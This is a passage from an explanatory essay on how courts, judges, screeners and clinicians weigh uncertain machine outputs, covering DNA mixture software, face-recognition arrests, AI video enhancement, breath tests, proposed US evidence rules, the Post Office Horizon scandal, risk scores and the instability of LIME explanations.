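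Thompson thinks analysts should repeat the analysis under different assumptions and report any large differences in the results. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagree. They say a laboratory should fix its threshold when it validates its equipment, because an analyst who tries several could choose the one that gives a convenient answer. With the variations Thompson proposes, and upper and lower bounds for each, a court could end up with twelve numbers, and nothing in the case would show which was best. To find out, laboratories need to test the software on samples whose contributors they already know, and Thompson agrees.

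Reruns can't identify the correct figure, as Kalafut and colleagues say, but they can show a court how much a single figure depends on the assumptions behind it. In this case a plain verdict would have been more stable than any number, because every run favoured exclusion. Kalafut and colleagues say the comparison hardly needed a ratio. The case never reached trial. According to Perlin and colleagues, the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

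The attempt to allow for error also went wrong. Kalafut and colleagues put the case's STRmix ratio at 0.11, or about 9 to 1 against contribution. The reported 24 probably came from the lower bound on that ratio, the only bound the analyst's report gave. A lower bound is cautious when the evidence points towards the suspect, but it makes an exclusion look stronger when the evidence points away from him. STRmix did not offer its users the upper bound.

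### How often the programs disagree

Two DNA analysis programs may have given opposite results in a New York murder case against Nick Hillary. Kalafut and colleagues report that STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favour of his having contributed DNA to scrapings from the victim's fingernails. They also quote an email in which Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016, and Hillary was acquitted.

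Such conflicts look uncommon. In *A tale of two PG systems*, Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins ran both programs on 48 mixtures they had prepared. The programs agreed on whether the result was supportive, non-supportive or inconclusive in about 91 percent of 152 comparisons. They disagreed on 14, and in 12 of those one program's result was inconclusive. Agreement was weaker for people who had contributed very little DNA, and it improved when the researchers lowered STRmix's threshold. Laboratories have also run many of their own tests of STRmix, including a study of 2,825 mixtures at 31 laboratories that *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes.

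In a 2021 draft review of DNA mixture interpretation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said there was "not enough publicly available data" for an independent assessment of reliability, as HSToday reported. NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft and considered newer studies before publishing the final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024). The final version covers 20 published comparisons of genotyping programs and sets out the information an assessor would need to judge a program's likelihood ratios, but it gives no single error rate for the field. It lists performance tests on samples similar to those in the case as future work. Such tests matter because a laboratory's good record on two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA is weak evidence of how well it would handle a four-person mixture with very little.

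### From a list of faces to "a match"

DNA software at least gives the court a number, but the scores from face recognition often don't reach the court. Face recognition software turns a face into a long list of measurements, compares it with the photographs in a database, and ranks the most similar ones. The scores measure resemblance, not the probability that two pictures show the same person. A search can return a full list of candidates even when the right person isn't in the database.

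Large databases make this worse because they contain more lookalikes. If a threshold lets through one in a million comparisons between different people, a search of 49 million photographs will return about 49 wrong faces. An examiner picks one candidate and sends the name to a detective. The detective may show that person's photograph to a witness, and if the witness chooses it, the file contains an identification but not the candidate's rank or score.

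Robert Williams's arrest began with a facial recognition search. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The following March, a Michigan State Police examiner ran a blurry still from the shop's security video through a database of 49 million photographs. The search returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams, ninth on the list according to records from his later lawsuit. The examiner's report carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

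A Detroit detective showed a loss-prevention contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's. She had seen the theft only on the same video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still beside his face to show that he was not the man in it. According to Kashmir Hill's report in *The New York Times* that June, one detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people on a face-recognition result alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

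The line-up mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing him with the same video was likely to see the resemblance too. Useful corroboration has to come from somewhere else, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or an alibi that fails.

In January 2025 *The Washington Post* examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their face-recognition searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people based on a software match, without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. The newspaper knew of at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. These figures don't show what share of searches lead to uncorroborated or wrongful arrests, and few departments publish enough data to calculate it.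 They do show that a written warning on the result is not enough to stop an arrest.

### Detail that the camera never recorded

An enhanced video can mislead jurors in a way that a name in a file cannot, because they think they are looking at the event. Some enhancement, such as brightening, is harmless because it changes every pixel by a known rule and the court can compare the result with the original.

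Enlarging a picture with AI is different because the software has to add detail that the recording doesn't contain. To make an image four times as wide and four times as high, it has to produce sixteen pixels for every original one. If the original pixel is mid-grey, the sixteen new pixels could all be mid-grey, or half could be black and half white with a sharp edge between them. Both patterns average to the same grey, so nobody can tell from the recording which is right. The software chooses whatever looks most plausible given the pictures in its training data. In 2020, a Duke University program called PULSE turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a crisp portrait of a white man.

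State v. Puloka, in King County, Washington, concerned a 2021 shooting outside a bar that killed three people. Joshua Puloka claimed self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with commercial AI software. The editor had no forensic training and did not know what videos the software had been trained on. The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original and had altered shapes and colours.

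In March 2024 the judge excluded it under the Frye test, which asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a method. Forensic video analysts did not accept this one. The judge also thought the evidence would confuse the issues, muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked. The ruling did not exclude the original, so the jury could still see it.

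Other courts may decide differently, or never consider the question. A year earlier, an AI-enhanced recording played a key part in a Florida retrial and conviction in which neither side raised any test for scientific evidence, according to the Visual Evidence Lab's *Video's Day in Court*. Puloka also shows that strict rules can hurt defendants, because the man charged with murder was the one offering the doubtful picture. In the California case, too, it was the defendant who benefited from the DNA software.

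### How mock jurors weigh the figures

Experts can state a ratio as a number or in words. On a scale common in US laboratories, a ratio from 2 to 99 is "limited support" and one of a million or more is "very strong support". STRmix's 24 and TrueAllele's 1.2 million would fall at opposite ends of the scale.

In *On the interpretation of likelihood ratios in forensic science evidence* (2014), Martire, Kemp and colleagues gave 404 people a summary of a burglary trial with expert evidence of low or high strength. When the expert said in words that the evidence gave weak support for guilt, some people treated it as a reason to doubt guilt. This is a mistake, since even weak support should raise the odds of guilt a little. When the expert used numbers, people changed their beliefs in closest line with what the expert intended and were least likely to make this mistake.

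People's expectations about each kind of evidence affect how they respond to numbers, so giving them a number isn't enough by itself. Thompson and Newman, in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (2015), had 541 people judge a case with either a DNA match or a shoeprint match. The expert gave a likelihood ratio, a verbal equivalent, or the chance that a random person would match. Verdicts varied with the strength of the DNA evidence in all three formats, but with the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave the chance of a random match. Many participants also misread the testimony, for example by treating the figure as the probability that the suspect was the source.

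Experiments that test the effect of admitting possible error are the most relevant to estimates shown as certain. In *How jurors evaluate fingerprint evidence* (2013), Garrett and Mitchell found that the exact wording of a match made little difference, whether the examiner just said that the prints matched or claimed near certainty. But people gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible. This supports the sceptics, who say wording matters little, and the critics, who object to leaving out the error.

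Garrett, Crozier and Grady extended the test in *Error rates, likelihood ratios, and jury evaluation of forensic evidence* (2020), with 897 mock jurors. Giving participants an error rate reduced guilty votes for fingerprint evidence but not for voice comparison, which they already distrusted. Error rates therefore matter most for methods that people think are infallible, probably including DNA.

These participants read short summaries, mostly online, and did not deliberate in a jury of twelve or hear a long cross-examination. Lower trust improves judgment only if it leads people to reject wrong results more often than right ones.

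### Washington's breath tests

Breath tests are a simpler case, because the size of the error is known and the limit is a single number. Suppose a driver's average reading is 0.083, the legal limit is 0.08, and the standard uncertainty is 0.004. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.075 to 0.091. By the same formula as for the lorry, the chance that the driver was really under the limit is

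Φ(−0.003/0.004) ≈ 0.23

or about 23 percent. A jury that hears only "0.083" has no way of knowing this.

In State v. Fausto (2010), a panel of King County District Court judges ruled that prosecutors could not use breath readings without a confidence interval. A court in neighbouring Snohomish County had taken a similar view of a blood test earlier that year. The Fausto judges objected that a bare figure so close to the legal limit would mislead jurors who didn't know that every measurement has some error. They did not find the machines inaccurate.

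The ruling did not last. In 2013 the Washington Court of Appeals held that a reading without an interval is still admissible. The missing interval affects how much weight the reading deserves, and the defence can bring it up at trial.

There is a good case for that result. Most readings are far from the limit. At 0.16, the same uncertainty leaves no realistic chance that the driver was under 0.08, and excluding the reading would deprive the jury of its best evidence. Washington's statute also defines one form of drunk driving by the alcohol concentration "as shown by analysis" of breath or blood, so the law comes a little closer to treating the machine's reading as the fact, as some sports do. And a defendant whose reading is close to the limit has a strong incentive to mention the error.

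This last argument assumes that the defendant's lawyer understands measurement and can afford an expert. Once the state's laboratory has calculated an interval, reporting it costs almost nothing, but a defendant who has to establish one independently may pay more than the fine. Courts could accept the reading alone in clear cases and require the interval near the limit, where it can change the verdict.

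### The proposed federal rule

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on software to show that the method is reliable and that she applied it reliably, so DNA ratios normally go through this check. But when a witness doesn't claim to be an expert, there is a gap. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

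In May 2025, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish a draft of a proposed Rule 707, with the Department of Justice against, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Under the draft, machine output offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as an expert's opinion. The draft exempted "basic scientific instruments", according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*.

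The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, summarised the public response in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Some commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors were already presenting AI output without experts. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some feared the rule would encourage parties to do without a human expert. The legal scholar Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

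The committee revised the draft in May 2026. It now covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice. Judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. Furman gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition system and does not know how it works.

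Once the judge admits the output, the draft rule would not require anyone to show the jury an error rate. The draft's explanatory note recognises that jurors may find it harder to discount a machine, since nobody can cross-examine it. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and is not reliable just because a machine produced it. The fingerprint experiments suggest that such a warning could have some effect, but it would tell jurors less than an error rate for the kind of sample in the case.

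The committee did not send the revised draft out for comment. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, it planned to consult technical experts first, at an October 2026 symposium that would also consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Before the symposium, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Rule 707 also would not cover the risk scores that some judges see at sentencing, because federal evidence rules don't apply there.

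### England's presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because the requirement was burdensome and did little good. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the older common-law presumption about machines took its place.

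The argument for the presumption is practical. Almost every prosecution now involves some computer record, such as a phone bill or a bank statement, and most of these records are accurate. If prosecutors had to prove each time that the computers had worked, trials would take longer and guilty people could go free on technicalities.

The presumption was wrong for the Post Office's Horizon system, which Fujitsu supplied and which kept the accounts of local post offices. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people, many of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought. Horizon displayed the shortfall as a single definite figure, and the accused often had no other record to dispute it with.

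In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. A confidence interval would not have helped the sub-postmasters, because the fault was a systematic error that the Post Office denied. They needed the system's error logs, because the presumption that computers work properly required defendants to produce evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the system worked. Fujitsu and the Post Office, their accuser, controlled those logs.

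The Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025 and asked how the law should treat evidence that software produces. Restoring the 1984 requirement would again burden parties who rely on phone bills and bank statements. A narrower reform would keep the presumption for routine records and require the party that controls a disputed system to disclose that system's known faults, error logs and test results.

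## Risk scores: do officials follow the number?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates the chance of a future event for one person. Judges see risk scores when they set bail or pass sentence, and child-welfare offices and hospitals use them too. These officials are better placed than jurors to doubt a machine's estimate. A juror may hear one DNA ratio in her life, whereas a judge sees scores every week, has information about the defendant that the score doesn't reflect, and can usually disregard the number. Judges often overrule risk scores, although critics of definite displays expect officials to follow them. Overruling a score does not always lead to a better decision.

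### From past cases to a band

A developer starts with records of people whose outcomes are known, such as defendants released before trial. The developer then uses a statistical model to weight age, earlier convictions, pending charges and similar facts by how strongly each was associated with the outcome. For a new defendant, the weights are combined into an estimated probability.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most tools in use are simple. They found only one that used modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, has nine factors, and its developers seem to have rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

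The estimates are only moderately accurate. In published tests of six pretrial tools, a defendant who went on to miss court or be rearrested got a higher score than one who did not between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures measure only how well the tools rank defendants. Few studies check calibration, so a court may not know whether the stated chances of reoffending are right. "Reoffending" usually means a new arrest or conviction, because nobody can count undetected crimes.

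Officials rarely see the estimated probability that a person will reoffend. COMPAS, a commercial tool, produces a chart with three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). For such a scale, the developer ranks a comparison group by estimated risk and divides it into ten equal parts, called deciles. A score of 8 means that about 70 percent of the group ranked lower, not that the person has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. The chance might be 35 percent, and the same person might score 5 in a comparison group with more high-risk people.

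Dividing the scale into low, medium and high hides more. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) sorts violent offenders into nine categories. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) gives the results for 618 people. Merging the nine categories into three bands produces this table.

| Band | Categories | People | Violent reoffenders | Rate in the band | Range of rates across its categories |
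|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–4 | 294 | 37 | 13% | 0–17% |
| Medium | 5–7 | 286 | 124 | 43% | 35–55% |
| High | 8–9 | 38 | 31 | 82% | 76–100% |

The label "medium" covers both a category where about a third of people reoffended and one where more than half did. The label "high" also doesn't show how little data it is based on. All nine people in category 9 reoffended, but nine is too few to conclude that the next person in it certainly will.

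The last step turns the risk band into a recommendation. New York City's Release Assessment gives the judge one of three: release on a promise to return, no release on those terms, or "consider all options" (Data Collaborative for Justice, 2025). By then the judge can't see the probability, the sample size or how close the defendant came to the next category. Somebody has also decided how much risk is too much, which is a value judgment that can't be derived from the data.

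### What a group rate says about one person

Suppose a defendant falls in a band where 120 of 200 earlier defendants reoffended. The group rate is 60 percent, and its 95 percent confidence interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200)

or about 53 to 67 percent. This interval is about the rate among everyone who would land in the band. The defendant himself either will reoffend or won't. With 20,000 past cases, the interval would shrink to less than a percentage point on either side, and he would be just as hard to predict.

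In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that courts also need a margin of error for the individual, which they said was enormous. They took a standard formula for the confidence interval of a proportion and set the sample size to one. In VRAG category 5, where 35 percent reoffended, the group interval was 27 to 44 percent and their individual interval was 3 to 91 percent. For the invented defendant, their method gives about 8 to 96 percent. They concluded that such tools were "virtually meaningless" for individuals, and some psychologists began advising colleagues not to report individual estimates.

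Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that the formula is meaningless when the real sample size is replaced with one. The formula requires a count of people who reoffended, and a 60 percent rate in a sample of one would make that count 0.6 of a person.

Imrey and Dawid show that a better formula would not have made the idea work. Suppose either that everyone in the band has a 60 percent risk of reoffending, or that 60 percent of them are certain to reoffend and 40 percent are certain not to. These are opposite claims about individuals, but they predict the same data. In both cases, if two people are chosen at random, both will reoffend 36 percent of the time, exactly one will 48 percent of the time, and neither will 16 percent of the time. Researchers could tell the two situations apart only by observing the same people repeatedly, which they can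 do with migraines, but a court can't keep releasing the same man to see how often he turns violent.

Hart, Michie and Cooke were right that a group rate doesn't reveal what one person will do, and that some of the groups were too small. But they shouldn't have calculated intervals for individuals or claimed that a tool is useless without one. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, shows how a group rate can still be useful with an example of two sisters who bet on whether the next penny from a jar will carry the Denver mint's mark. If 19 of 111 earlier pennies did, a ticket that pays a dollar for a Denver penny is worth about 17 cents. The next penny either has the mark or doesn't, but a sister who ignored the earlier draws would lose money.

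The group interval, 53 to 67 percent, matters to a court that detains people above some threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent, the whole interval is above it, so a better estimate of the group's rate would probably not change the decision. If the threshold is 65 percent, the true rate could easily be on either side. Mossman and Sellke say the court should still go by the estimate, much as baseball follows its cameras on a close pitch. That makes sense if the threshold already reflects how bad each kind of mistake is.

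A statement such as "about 60 percent of people with this score reoffended" would be more informative than "high risk", with an uncertainty interval added when the sample was small. People could still dispute how well that rate applies to a particular defendant. He may have had a disabling injury that the tool doesn't record, another tool may put him in a group with a different rate, and rates from one city or decade may not hold in another.

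### The warnings in *Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart with high scores on all three bars. It also carried a caution that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison, or for how long.

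The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS's maker would not disclose how the tool weighted the factors.

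The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but must not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also ordered that every sentencing report with a COMPAS score carry a list of those limits, together with these cautions:

- The company treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret.
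- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately put minority offenders in the higher-risk categories.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

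This list gives a judge several reasons to doubt the score but doesn't help the judge decide how much to discount it. None of the cautions includes an error rate or the share of people with that score who reoffended.

*Loomis* is a discouraging example because the judge cited the score despite having one caution in front of him. He later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. He may have been right, but people are poor at judging what they would have done without a piece of information. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, added that courts may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it, though an appeal court would struggle to tell from a transcript which of the two a judge had done.

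Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans with jury experience real past cases and a machine's prediction for each defendant. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language and adding that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference. Judges might respond differently, but this is the closest test of the court's remedy, and it suggests that the warnings have little effect.

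Admitting possible error had more effect in the fingerprint experiments, perhaps because few people think crime predictions are infallible to begin with.

### Kentucky judges and the default

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, but judges could overrule it. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, from 63 to 100 percent. It rose by 4 points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The median judge overruled the default about two times in three.

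Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found that judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect but then drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants rose slightly along with the releases. Before-and-after comparisons can pick up other changes in a state, but a gap between 4 points and 37 leaves little doubt that judges were not simply obeying the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a sentencing tool in Virginia lost influence in a similar way. Both declines are the opposite of what we would expect if officials became complacent as they got used to a machine.

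The recommendations still had some effect apart from the predictions behind them. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky's recommendations to judges changed while the predictions stayed the same, and bail decisions shifted with the recommendations. One possible reason is that a recommendation to release partly protects a judge from blame if the defendant commits a crime.

Judges elsewhere have also been reluctant to follow advice to release. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from recommendations to release as much as 66 percent of the time, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. Judges also differ widely from one another. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 percent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed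 them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who departed from the advice often put more weight on criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did. What RAND knew about the judges left about half of the variation unexplained.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

A judge who agrees with a tool may have reached the same conclusion alone. To separate influence from agreement, Imai and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores in a real court, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they gave a judge the scores and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random selection of cases and withheld them in the rest. The PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime on separate six-level scales, and has a yes-or-no flag for new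 violent crime. The judge chose between release on a signature and cash bail.

When the judge saw the PSA, the decision matched its recommendation about 70 percent of the time, but little of that agreement came from deference. The team's later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that showing the PSA raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the judge would have agreed about 64 percent of the time without seeing it. Showing the PSA changed the judge's decision in roughly one in six of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed.

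These changes did not measurably improve the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that across 1,891 cases, the judge made about as many mistakes of each kind with the PSA as without it. An early analysis had found signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but the later null result held for both sexes. The trial had enough cases to rule out a dramatic effect, but if half were in each group, it could easily have missed a change of three or four percentage points. It also covered very few decision-makers.

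The judge mostly disregarded the PSA and lost little by doing so. Always following it would have led to more mistakes overall, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

### When judges overrule a better tool

Officials can also make worse decisions by disregarding a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who received cases more or less at random and could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule.

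The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and the two groups seem to have used different information. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted misconduct poorly.

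An earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a similar weakness. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at almost the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too harsh with low-risk people whose charge was serious. In a simulation, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. These figures depend on guesses about what detained defendants would have done, and the model was more sophisticated than the tools most courts use. But underreliance is clearly a problem in bail courts, and critics of definite displays give it little attention.

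### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

Overruling a tool helps most in the cases where the tool is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether working officials do so in those cases. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, screeners have seen a model's score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of serious trouble later, such as removal from home. For a time, the system calculated some of the model's inputs incorrectly, so some scores were too high or too low.

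*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

Screeners agreed with the score less often when it was wrong. That alone would not show that they used the tool well, because someone who ignored the score would do the same. But the researchers also found that screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to the score and still resisted many of its errors.

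The screeners had several advantages over people in a typical experiment. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. They had handled many similar calls, so an odd score stood out, and they had the authority to disagree with it. Participants in laboratory studies of crime prediction usually get a short description with the same facts the algorithm uses, so they have little reason beyond a hunch to overrule it.

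These advantages help screeners catch some errors more than others. A screener can notice that a score doesn't fit a family's record, because the record is on her screen. She is much less likely to notice that a model was trained on years of investigations that targeted poor families, since every score would look normal. The fault in Allegheny County was in the inputs, which made it relatively easy to catch.

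The evidence from courts and the hotline suggests that officials don't simply defer to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of overreliance in the courtroom studies they reviewed. Some officials do defer to machine estimates, however. The Detroit detectives who arrested Robert Williams trusted a face-recognition match despite a written warning. They had no suspect of their own before the match, whereas a judge setting bail would have reached a decision without the score.

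### Sepsis alerts

Hospital staff receive risk scores in the middle of other work, often as an alert when a patient's score crosses a threshold. Many of these alerts concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used commercial model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 18 percent of stays. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed 67 percent of all patients with sepsis.

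A doctor who treated every alert as a diagnosis would be wrong about seven times in eight. Missing alerts may be more dangerous, because the absence of an alert is also a verdict, even though nothing appears on the screen. A nurse who assumed that a patient with no alert was safe would miss two-thirds of the cases.

Doctors using a different system, TREWS, did not accept its alerts automatically. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of its use at five hospitals. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those they evaluated. When a clinician confirmed a sepsis patient's alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner than for other sepsis patients. Clinicians may have confirmed the most obvious cases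 first, so the alerts did not necessarily cause the faster orders.

Arabi and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, a trial with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. Computers calculated the same alert on every ward, using a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing and alertness, but the researchers randomised when each ward began to see it. Patients were about 15 percent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alert. Staff were also more likely to order a prompt blood test for lactate, which helps show how ill a patient is. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from staff examining patients again after an alert, whether or not they believed it.

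## Model explanations: do they reveal doubt or hide it?

A doctor who receives a sepsis alert may want to know why the model raised it before acting. Many systems now show an explanation with the verdict, which their designers hope will help people notice when the verdict is wrong. But the explanation is also an estimate, made by a program that tries to work out which inputs mattered to the model, and the screen rarely shows how wrong it might be.

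Explanations commonly take three forms. A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model most, such as a patch of lung on an X-ray. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for the output, often as a bar chart. A language model can also write out its reasons in sentences. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (how closely it reflects the model's computation) from its plausibility (how sensible it looks to a person). Readers can judge only plausibility by looking at an explanation.

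Explanations can expose bad models. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, an attribution method, and tried it on a program that sorted newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The program was 94 percent accurate on test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would have trusted a program that was likely to fail on other texts.

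### How two runs of LIME can disagree

LIME doesn't look inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features switched off at random, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a much simpler model, in which every feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, by choosing the amounts that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the real model's output for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The largest amounts become the explanation.

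Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of default at 80 percent. The applicant has missed a payment and has a new job. Each run of LIME happens to draw three of the four possible copies of the applicant's data.

| Missed payment | New job | Model's estimate | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | drawn | drawn |
| Yes | No | 40% | drawn | not drawn |
| No | Yes | 35% | not drawn | drawn |
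| No | No | 30% | drawn | drawn |

In run 1, the best-fitting simple model starts at 30 points and adds 10 for the missed payment and 40 for the new job. In run 2, it also starts at 30 but adds 45 for the missed payment and 5 for the new job. Each model fits its three copies exactly. A loan officer would blame the new job after seeing the first chart, but the missed payment after seeing the second.

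Real runs use far more copies, often thousands, but real cases also have far more features, so no run covers every combination. More copies make the runs agree with each other without necessarily making them right. If LIME uses all four copies here, with a weight of 1 for the original, a half for each copy with one change and a quarter for the copy with both, it assigns about 33 points to the missed payment and about 28 to the new job. Yet removing the missed payment alone would lower the estimate by 45 points, and removing the new job alone by 40. The model reacts mainly to the combination, which a sum of separate amounts cannot express, so this error is systematic, unlike the random disagreement between runs.

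In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues measured the disagreement by running LIME 100 times on the same case. They used artificial data with eight features, so they knew which three determined the answer in each region. Different runs sometimes picked different top features, and for some cases LIME mostly picked features that mattered across the whole dataset rather than for that case. When they narrowed the range LIME draws its copies from to a tenth of its width, it recovered the right features in the case they tried. That width therefore affects the explanation much as an analyst's threshold affects a DNA ratio, and a user who sees only the chart doesn't know what width the software used.

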